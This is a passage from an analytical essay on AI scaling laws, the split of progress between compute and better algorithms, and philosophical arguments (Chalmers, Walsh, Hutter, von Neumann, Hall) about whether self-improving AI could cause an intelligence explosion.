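where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to results. A/N^α is the error that comes from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the error that comes from having too little data. E is the part that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) put α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

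Training compute is about 6 × N × D operations, so developers must divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more data. If they divide it in the best way, the formula reduces to roughly L = E + k/C^0.15, where C is compute and k is a constant. Suppose a model's loss is 0.5 above the floor E, and its developers want to lower it in steps of 0.1. The last column of the table assumes that compute grows fourfold a year and nothing else improves.

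| Loss above the floor | Compute needed | Time at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 4.4 times as much | 1.1 years |
| 0.4 to 0.3 | 6.8 times as much | 1.4 years |
| 0.3 to 0.2 | 15 times as much | 1.9 years |
| 0.2 to 0.1 | 100 times as much | 3.3 years |

The four steps together take about 46,000 times the original compute, and the fifth would take an infinite amount. The same proportional improvement always multiplies the compute by the same factor, which is about 100 for each halving of the distance to the floor.

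*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these laws let developers estimate how much a model will improve before they pay for an expensive training run. But the laws don't directly measure intelligence. E is a limit on how well a model can predict the next token, and a system could keep improving at mathematics long after its predictions of ordinary text had stopped getting better.

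Researchers have to look at test scores to connect compute with ability. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They found that ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. At that rate, a model that starts at 50% would reach 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times.

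Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued that when an ability seems to appear suddenly as models grow, the scoring method often produces the jump. If a sum has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets the whole sum right about 11% of the time. At 99% a step, it gets the whole sum right about 90% of the time. A graph of correct answers therefore shows a leap even if accuracy on each step has improved smoothly, so the leap need not mean that larger models differ in kind from smaller ones.

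### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training systems by reward), published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. It describes a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then progress slowed, and search and learning, two general methods that could use more computing power, overtook those programs. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had found it satisfying to build in their own knowledge.

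In the essay, Sutton called the contents of finished minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", though people often read it as an argument that intelligence is simple. Because of that complexity, he argued, researchers should stop trying to write those contents by hand and instead build methods that could find them, as Turing had proposed.

A year later, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell smoothly as compute increased over about seven powers of ten, and that details such as the network's depth and width made little difference. GPT-3 followed within months. Its design was nearly the same as GPT-2's, but it had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many, and could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that training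 larger networks of this kind might be enough to reach human-level ability.

But the 2020 paper wrongly advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models and relatively little for more data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trace the error to small test models, the omission of some parameters from the count and a poorly chosen training schedule. Hoffmann's group trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better on almost every task. Developers who wanted to scale up still had to decide how to divide compute between model size and data, and for two years the field had the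 wrong answer.

After GPT-4 in 2023, gains came increasingly from what developers did after pretraining, the main round of training on text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of loss, measured on unseen text from its own code. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. It concludes that OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These methods also use extra compute, but at a different stage, so their success doesn't show that design matters more than scale.

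Pretraining has since improved again. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, although Ord suspects that the acceleration may be an artefact of the measurement. Steady growth in compute alone would not easily explain such an abrupt change.

### How much came from compute and how much from better methods

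The share of progress that comes from compute depends heavily on how one measures it. Mertens and colleagues credit compute with 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The best model in their data from early 2025, GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times the compute of the best one from 2023, while improvements shared across the field were worth only another factor of 7.5. In powers of ten, that is 3.7 from compute and 0.9 from shared methods. But for smaller models, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers.

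Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, came to a very different conclusion in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan wrote that December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

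The figure is surprisingly low. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a 2026 model that stayed below 10^26 used at most about five times as much compute. If training compute had grown fourfold each year, it would have increased 64-fold over those three years. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and a fivefold increase in compute can't explain much of that improvement.

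The two results partly answer different questions. Mertens and colleagues covered models only up to March 2025, when reasoning models were new, and their final frontier model was unusually large and used compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models. They also relied on public estimates of training compute, which Kaplan reports have typically been too high for Claude. Such overestimates would make compute look more important than it was. Kaplan's account is better evidence about progress since early 2025 because Kaplan knows the actual figures, but it covers only one company.

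Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency from algorithmic progress fall between these positions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, needed a lasting measure of ability, since most tests become too easy within a year or two. They gave each model a number for capability and each test a number for difficulty, assumed that a model scores 50% when the two are equal, and fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. This put every model on one scale, so they could compare how much compute different generations needed for the same capability. They estimated that efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

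Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for the gain from better methods, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. The figure from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, includes better data and later stages of training. If compute grows fourfold a year and the two effects multiply, each estimate can be used to calculate the share of progress that comes from better methods.

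| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Share of progress from better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 33% |
| 3 times | Older estimates | 44% |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 56% |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 62% |
| 50 times | High end of Epoch AI's range | 74% |

The factors multiply, so the shares are calculated from their logarithms. For a sixfold gain, the share is log 6 / (log 6 + log 4), or 56%. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an informal estimate of 60% or 80%, which is closest to the last two rows of the table.

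Higher estimates tend to measure something else. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match a level some model has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objects that the result relies on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A later model can easily look efficient compared with one of those. Catching up is also easier than leading, since a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute.

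### Better methods that need scale to work

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence against treating better methods and more compute as separate contributions, as all these calculations do. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they took a small modern Transformer, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Going back to an LSTM, the older design that reads text one token after another, increased the compute needed by only a factor of 7.9.

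They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to the Transformer multiplied efficiency by 352. Chinchilla's correction, which also matters more at larger scales, multiplied it by another 3.7. Everything else in their reconstruction contributed a factor of only about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes account for 88% of the gain they could explain.

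The apparently steady stream of inventions may therefore have been mostly two inventions, which became more valuable as developers bought more chips. A laboratory that adopted the Transformer in 2017 but never enlarged its models would have gotten little of the benefit.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. The experiments used less than 10^18 operations, and the conclusion is an extrapolation to 10^23. The study also leaves out most of the gain from better data and later training, and Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the recent progress. That would help explain why models kept improving in the past year although training compute grew little, which scale-dependent designs alone cannot explain.

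*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the causation may run the other way. Researchers looked for methods that suited large models because compute was growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found methods that suited small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the distortion is small when a company compares one year's methods with the next. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a new model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and last year's methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, an apparent gain of 3.3 times. Testing the new methods at last year's compute of 10^25 operations gives a gain of 2.5 times. The error becomes large only when researchers measure an old invention against many years of growth in compute, as the historical studies do.

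### The strong and weak forms of the scale claim

The evidence is against the strong form of the scale claim, which holds that intelligent systems share one design and differ only in scale. An LSTM and a Transformer with the same compute and data can differ widely in performance, and so can two Transformers whose developers divided the same compute budget differently. If Kaplan is right about recent progress, the best systems of 2026 are better than those of 2023 mainly because their developers knew more about how to build and train them.

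The weak form, that a suitable learner becomes more intelligent when it gets more compute and data, has held up very well. Pachocki (2026) defends something close to it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Primates fit the weak form too, since adding neurons to the standard primate brain seems to have worked better than adding them to a rodent brain. But it matters that the learner is suitable, because how much it gains from scale depends on its design, and finding a design that gains more requires invention.

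The same increase in scale goes with a much larger improvement in brains than in trained networks. People have about three times as many neurons as gorillas. If a developer made a network three times as large and trained it on three times the data, compute would rise ninefold. By the rule from the exam results, a model that scored 50% would then score 68%, a useful gain but far smaller than the difference between a gorilla and a person. The comparison is rough, because neurons are not equivalent to parameters and exam scores don't fully measure intelligence. But it suggests that the extra neurons were only part of what made people different. Language and teaching are the obvious candidates for much of the rest. AI models have had the benefit of both from the start, because their training data is largely a record of what people have already worked out.

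## Rising, unlimited and accelerating intelligence

If progress depends on better designs as well as more chips, smarter machines could help by inventing those designs. Even if each generation of machines builds a smarter one, how far and how fast intelligence would rise depends on the size of the gains.

### Smarter every time, but by how much

Each generation of machines can be given a score for intelligence. The scores are strictly increasing if each is higher than the one before, even slightly. They are unbounded if, for any given score, some generation eventually passes it. They are accelerating if the gains grow from one generation to the next or from one year to the next. The four series in the table all start at 100 and are strictly increasing.

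| Gain in each generation | After 2 generations | After 10 | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on | 115.5 | 121.3 | 121.4 | 121.4 |
| 10 points, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on (10 divided by the generation number) | 115 | 129.3 | 151.9 | None |
| 10 points every time | 120 | 200 | 1,100 | None |
| 10% every time | 121 | 259 | 1.4 million | None |

Chalmers uses the percentages in the top row to illustrate diminishing returns. Every machine in that row is smarter than its designer, but the total gain never passes about 21%, because the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches about 1.214.

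The gains in the next row also shrink towards nothing, but Ord points out that gains can shrink slowly enough for the total to have no limit, as they do here. This would be a very slow route to high intelligence, since the score takes 12,367 generations to reach 200 and about 272 million to reach 300. After two generations, the series with a limit is slightly ahead of this one, so we can't tell from early results whether a limit exists. With a steady gain of 10 points per generation, the score rises without limit but doesn't accelerate. The last row is the only one in which the score rises, has no limit and accelerates.

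Walsh (2016) observes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a system might improve itself infinitely many times and never more than double its original intelligence. In Walsh's example, each improvement is half the size of the last, so a system that starts at 1 adds ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and gets ever closer to 2 without reaching it.

The doubling depends on that first gain of a half, because gains that halve each time add up to twice the first one. Diminishing returns can still allow a very large rise if the gains shrink slowly. If each gain were 99% of the last, a machine that started at 100 and first gained 10 points would level off at 1,100.

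Acceleration over time doesn't guarantee an unlimited rise either. Suppose the first generation takes a year and adds 10 points, and each later generation adds half as many points as the one before in a quarter of the time. Progress runs at 10 points a year, then 20, then 40, doubling with each generation. Yet the total gain never passes 20 points, and the process ends within 16 months.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

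Chalmers set out the case for an intelligence explosion so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false:

1. There will be AI, meaning artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which surpasses every human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which surpasses every human by far.
4. So there will be AI++.

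Each premise holds only if no defeater intervenes. Chalmers also sets generous time limits of centuries for AI and decades for each step after it.

Chalmers expects AI for two main reasons. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

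The step to AI+ relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer children. Brain simulation isn't either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Chalmers thought machine learning would be extendible, since developers could improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Walsh objected that progress in learning algorithms had been neither especially rapid nor easy, and that the algorithms often stop improving on a particular task. Evidence from the decade since supports Chalmers on this point, because larger networks, longer training and better methods have kept producing more capable models.

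The step from AI+ to AI++ is a proof by induction, which establishes a starting point and a rule for getting from each case to the next. The first AI+ is AI₁, its creator is AI₀, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, must be created by AIₙ and be at least δ more intelligent than it. The rule is that if one system is at least δ more intelligent than another, it can create something at least δ more intelligent than anything the other can create.

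For example, suppose AI₀ scores 100 and creates AI₁, which scores 110, so δ is 10. AI₁ is 10 points more intelligent than AI₀, so by the rule it can create a system that scores at least 120. That system can create one that scores 130, and with enough steps the series passes any level.

Chalmers's rule depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The rule is stronger than the one Good's argument needed, which required only that a smarter designer could do better by some amount. Good's rule allows the gains to shrink as they do in the top row of the table, which Chalmers's fixed minimum gain prevents.

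The thesis only has to hold until AI++ is reached. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, reaching it takes 49 generations when each is 10% more intelligent than the last, and 463 when each is 1% more intelligent.

The conclusion also depends on how fast intelligence rises. In a 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers discusses Hanson's objection that the argument proves too little, because human intelligence is already rising by other means and would eventually reach AI++. Chalmers answers that average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add only 90 points in 300 years. Even if a rise at that pace had no limit, it would not be an explosion.

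### Three ways the proportionality thesis could fail

Chalmers names an upper limit on intelligence, diminishing returns, and a weak link between intelligence and design ability.

Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the highest intelligence possible. Walsh replies that there is equally little reason to think the limit is far above us. Chalmers's argument is stronger, because the known constraints on brains, such as the energy that neurons use and the slowness of long nerve fibres, don't apply to machines in the same form. This makes it likely that intelligence can rise above the human level, but it doesn't show how far.

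Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, and the philosopher David Thorstad is among those who have since pressed the objection. But Chalmers suspects that returns might even increase, with a 10% gain in ability leading to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. As evidence, he says that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance.

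The example shows that a small difference in ability can have large effects. Lewis (2026) makes a similar point about football in *General capability*. Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times as fast as a typical professional or kick the ball ten times as hard, yet the best players can earn many times as much as the rest. But the thesis is about how intelligent a designer is compared with what it designs, not about the size of the effects, and the first computers were not more intelligent than Turing.

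Chalmers also argues that even if intelligence soon levelled off, a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. In the 2012 reply, he imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Such a being would be enormously powerful, but its existence would not show that intelligence itself had kept rising.

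Walsh's main concern is the link between intelligence and design ability. Walsh argues that proponents confuse being able to do a task with being able to get better at it. People find it much easier to improve at a particular task than at learning in general. Similarly, AlphaZero's skill at Go was no help in designing Go programs. The objection is weaker for models that write much of the code at AI companies, since programming is part of building AI, but it still holds for abilities that designers don't use.

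Chalmers can avoid this problem by applying the argument to a narrower ability, such as programming, instead of intelligence. Let G be a system's programming ability, and let G′ be the highest G of any system it can create. The argument works only if G′ grows at least in proportion to G. Then, if people score 100 and can create a system that scores 110, that system can create one that scores at least 121, and the scores grow at least as fast as those in the last row of the table.

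This version does not require agreement on what intelligence is, but it leaves another gap, because programming ability might rise enormously without much improvement in the ability to solve scientific or social problems. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, but expects that systems with great design ability could at least build others with the abilities people care about.

### The 2012 exchange

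In one of the 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which require each generation to gain at least δ.

That answers the objection to the logic, but the definition can't guarantee that such machines will exist. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator, and the second is 5% more intelligent than the first. By Chalmers's definition, the second machine doesn't count as AI₂, so the series stops at AI₁, although infinitely many slightly smarter machines could follow. Whether there will be an AI₂ depends on whether the proportionality thesis is true.

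Chalmers accepted that the issue was difficult and that the argument's success might largely depend on it. He restated the thesis as follows: among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. He called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on it.

The same reply includes a parody suggested by a teacher at one of Chalmers's talks. Suppose we teach someone to become a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers notes that a teacher who is 10% better than another need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the brain's capacity may limit what any teacher can achieve. The comparison is not exact, because designers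 of AI can enlarge the machine, while teachers have to work with the brains their pupils have. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, and few people would accept its conclusion without evidence that better teachers produce proportionately better teachers.

### What a change of scale can alter

Saying that one machine is smarter than another requires only an ordering, but saying that a 10% gain led to another 10% gain requires a scale on which ratios are meaningful. Lewis explains the difference with temperature. A rise from 1°C to 2°C is as large as a rise from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin scale because it starts at absolute zero. IQ has no such zero, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not 50% more intelligent than one with an IQ of 100. Even Chalmers's definition of AI++ needs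 more than an ordering, since it compares the gap between AI++ and people with the gap between people and mice.

Chess shows how much depends on the choice of scale. As Ord explains, a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent, gains 100 points a year, and never draws.

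| Years | Gain in Elo rating | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. When a rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning grow exponentially and the chance of winning levels off, although all three measures describe the same games. Ord points out that one could equally call the programs' progress exponential, and doubts that either description is the correct one.

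The odds of winning also don't show how much better one player is than another. The best chess programs would never lose to a person, however many games they played. Yet Lewis suggests people might hesitate to call them infinitely better, because they win largely by never making a clear mistake.

Walsh's series can also look like an explosion. Its scores are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, so their distances from the limit of 2 are 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. Scoring each machine by 1 divided by its distance from the limit gives 1, 2, 4 and 8, doubling with every generation. This scale would be natural if the distance represented how many mistakes a machine makes, since each generation would make half as many as the last.

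Chalmers acknowledges that almost any measure on which the argument works can be converted into one on which it fails. He therefore accepts only measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. This excludes some strange scales, but few people have a firm intuition about what it would mean to be 10% more intelligent than Turing.

Some conclusions hold on a wide range of scales. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either one grows without limit, the other does too. A measure and its logarithm are similar. If the measure runs 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, its logarithm runs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and neither has a limit. A scale with a top score isn't similar to either.

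| Claim | Still true after taking logarithms? | Still true on a scale with a top score? |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation is smarter than the last | Yes | Yes |
| No generation overtakes some particular system | Yes | Yes |
| The scores pass every number | Yes | No |
| The scores go to infinity in a finite time | Yes | No |
| The gains are getting larger | Not always | Not always |
| Growth is exponential or faster | Not always | Not always |

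So a claim that intelligence is accelerating means little until someone specifies the scale. A claim that scores go to infinity is more robust, but the infinity can still result from the choice of measure. Ord gives the example of the average time between a machine's failures, which rises towards infinity as the machine's success rate approaches 100%. At 100% the average is infinite, but the machine has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task, which is possible for simple tasks and does not make it infinitely intelligent. Ord compares this with what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that disappears when they measure the same thing in another way.

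### Whether AI progress has accelerated

The choice of scale also affects graphs of current progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes skilled people. Time horizons have grown exponentially, while the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine many tests into one score, has risen in closer to a straight line. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same progress on different vertical axes. If equal increases in time horizon were equal increases in capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

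Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports faster progress on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which gives models five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools. Epoch measured one of the three, the time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, so steady exponential growth did not count as acceleration. On an ordinary scale, the time horizon would have been accelerating all along.

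The measures that show AI progress speeding up differ on how much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the index rose 90% faster from April 2024 and that the time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024.

Lewis suspects that some of the acceleration may come from the tests. Epoch combines test results into a single score by assuming that results on every test rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, and that only the curve's position and steepness differ between tests. Real tests fit such a curve only roughly, and assuming another shape would change the size of the gaps between models. Test designers also choose problems that separate the current models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. These choices affect the order of the models much less. There is good evidence that models have kept improving, and reasonable evidence that they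 have recently improved faster at programming and mathematics, but much weaker evidence about how intelligence as a whole is growing.

### What it would mean for intelligence to explode

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserves the term "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in a finite time. A singularity therefore requires intelligence to have no upper limit, but an intelligence explosion does not.

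Intelligence clearly has a limit in some settings. If the world consisted only of noughts and crosses, a player could play perfectly with a simple strategy, and more speed would not make it more intelligent. Perfect play also exists in chess, since a program could in principle follow every line to the end of the game. That takes far too much computation, so real programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks the real world is vastly richer than chess, and possibly unlimited.

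Hutter and Legg had earlier proposed a general measure of intelligence that scores every agent between 0 and 1. The score is the agent's expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent based on Solomonoff induction, has the highest score. No computer can run AIXI, but machines could come ever closer to it. Hutter says this upper bound, taken at face value, would make an explosion impossible.

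The top score of 1 is weaker evidence of a limit on intelligence than it looks. The measure averages performances that each have a maximum, so the average must have one too. Recording any unlimited quantity x as x/(1 + x) also keeps it below 1, turning 9 into 0.9 and 99 into 0.99. A better reason to believe in a limit is that no agent can beat AIXI's average, which remains true on any scale that ranks agents in the same order.

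Hutter considers converting scores the other way, from I to 1/(1 − I), which goes to infinity as I approaches 1. He doubts this would correspond to a real explosion, because the original scale seems more natural to him. But he allows that a tiny lead near the top might decide which agent survives or holds power, as split seconds decide a race.

It is also unclear who would notice an intelligence explosion. If a society of software minds and the simulated world they live in ran faster and faster, the inhabitants would notice no change, because everything around them would have sped up equally. People outside would see events too fast to follow and might not recognise them as intelligent. If only the minds sped up, they would have more time to think about each observation but would learn less between thoughts. Chalmers replies that some processes would probably not speed up, so the inhabitants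 could compare themselves with those, and that better algorithms would make differences they could detect.

For practical purposes, the most important of Hutter's questions is where people stand on the scale. If we are far below the top, the rise of machines could look like an explosion to us even if intelligence has a limit. If we are close to the top, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but not beyond our understanding. Hutter doubts that people are that close, but can't rule it out.

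## Whether a system can design one smarter than itself

A chain of ever smarter machines is possible only if each machine can design one more intelligent than itself. There are old arguments that this is impossible in principle. The mathematician John von Neumann described one of them in 1948 and explained its flaw.

### Von Neumann's complexity threshold

Living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. This conflicts with an argument von Neumann described in a lecture called *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He observed that a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus the equipment to read and follow that description. By that reasoning, the builder should be more complicated than its product, and after enough generations the machines would be too simple to build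 anything.

Von Neumann resolved the conflict by designing, on paper, a machine that reproduces itself from a supply of loose parts. It has three components and a set of instructions:

- The constructor builds whatever machine the instructions describe.
- The copier duplicates the instructions without interpreting them.
- The controller runs the constructor and then the copier, puts the copied instructions into the new machine and releases it.

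If the instructions describe these three components, the machine builds another like itself. The instructions don't have to describe themselves, because the copier gives the new machine a copy of them.

The constructor can also build machines larger and more complicated than itself, given longer instructions. If the instructions also describe an extra component, the offspring will have it, and a chance error in that part of the instructions will change the component without stopping the machine from reproducing. Over many generations, a line of such machines could become more complicated, as living things have.

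Von Neumann returned to the subject in lectures he gave the following year, which were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He concluded that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines more complex than themselves, in a process that "can become explosive". He thought this size was probably in the millions of parts, but had no good estimate.

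This differs from Good's argument because Good's machine has to write the longer instructions itself, while von Neumann's gets them from someone else or from chance. Bacteria are well above the threshold, since they reproduce and evolve, but they don't design anything. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describe the threshold as the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection. A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, proves that a threshold exists for a precisely defined "generation rank", but that rank concerns the ability to reproduce. Von Neumann had a broader concept, which he called "complication" and described as "the potentiality to do things", but he admitted that he did not know how to measure it.

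His work does show that a maker need not be more complicated than its product. Evolution also shows that intelligent beings can descend from ancestors with no intelligence. But evolution took billions of years of variation and selection, so we can learn little from it about whether a designer could do the same deliberately, or quickly.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a similar threshold for AI. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without help only if it can obtain an adequate description of itself and simulate its own behaviour. They find no evidence that today's language models can do this. A model has no established access to its own parameters, and there are far too many of them to fit into the text it can read at once.

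The mathematical result behind the conjecture covers self-contained programs that can turn themselves into any other program. A machine can be a good designer without this ability. An AI system can edit the code that trains its successor and start the training run without looking at its own parameters. People didn't need a description of their own brains to build chess programs that beat every human player.

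### Hall on the bootstrap fallacy

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), J. Storrs Hall looked for a comparable threshold in learning, which he called "universality". A program that reached it could improve itself without limit. Many researchers thought this idea was a mistake, the "bootstrap fallacy", because every program built to improve itself had stalled at a disappointingly low level.

Universality requires more than the ability to design an equal. If people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine can presumably build another like it, and the chain could continue forever with no gain in intelligence. Hall also tried to separate speed from intelligence. He estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, faster hardware would let the same software do a human lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, but the extra speed would not mean the software could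 learn new kinds of things.

Hall found three arguments against universality. The first is that no known intelligence has it. Chimpanzees learn, but they would never create even a chimpanzee-level AI however long they worked at it, and people may just have a higher limit. The second is the record of AI research. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, and programmers had to add new skills to the general ones. Even Eurisko, one of the most promising programs, eventually stopped making progress.

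The third argument is about inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to choose between explanations that fit the same data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 and expects 8 is assuming a simple rule. Strong assumptions speed up learning when they are right, but wrong ones can keep the learner from finding the right explanation. So it seems that any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn.

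The argument from AI's record is weaker than it was in 2007, because today's models learn broadly, though that isn't evidence of unlimited self-improvement.

On the other side, Hall saw no apparent barrier to ever better approximations of Solomonoff induction, which can detect any regularity in a string of symbols. But Legg's theorem implies that these approximations must eventually become more complex. Hall also drew two analogies from biology. Cells reproduce themselves although no factory does, so engineers' failure to build something doesn't prove it impossible. Evolution got past single-celled life even though every new structure increases the number of possibilities to search, so there may be a way to keep the search manageable, which programmers could copy.

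Hall also argues that many of us feel no fixed limit to what we could learn with enough time, but admits that others reach one in mathematics or music. People have nearly the same genes as chimpanzees but have spread over the whole planet, which Hall thought required a difference in kind, such as an unlimited ability to learn. The comparison with chimpanzees is weak evidence, because more reliable copying of skills between generations could explain much of people's wider spread.

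Hall found the argument from the scientific community the most convincing. Individual scientists forget things, become less open to new ideas and die, but the community keeps what they learn and has repeatedly replaced its basic theories, even when the new ones contradicted everyday intuition. Its members also have different biases, so together they can try approaches that any one of them would miss. Hall reasoned that if engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that works like a whole scientific community, and he concluded that universality is possible.

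A few centuries of scientific progress can't show that progress has no limit, because they would look much the same if the limit were far away. Science has also added far more to what people know than to how intelligent they are. But accumulated knowledge makes people better designers, and it is reasonable to expect that a community of human-level machines could design something beyond the ability of any one member.

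Hall thought the average person might fall just short of universality, and guessed that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might then just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. He expected a slower takeoff than others feared because he thought unlimited improvement would take a community of machines at the level of research scientists. He also predicted, wrongly, that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming is now one of the things AI does best.

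### Alexander's theorem

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Samuel Alexander (2019) proved that under certain conditions a designer is always more intelligent than its product. Alexander measured intelligence with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.

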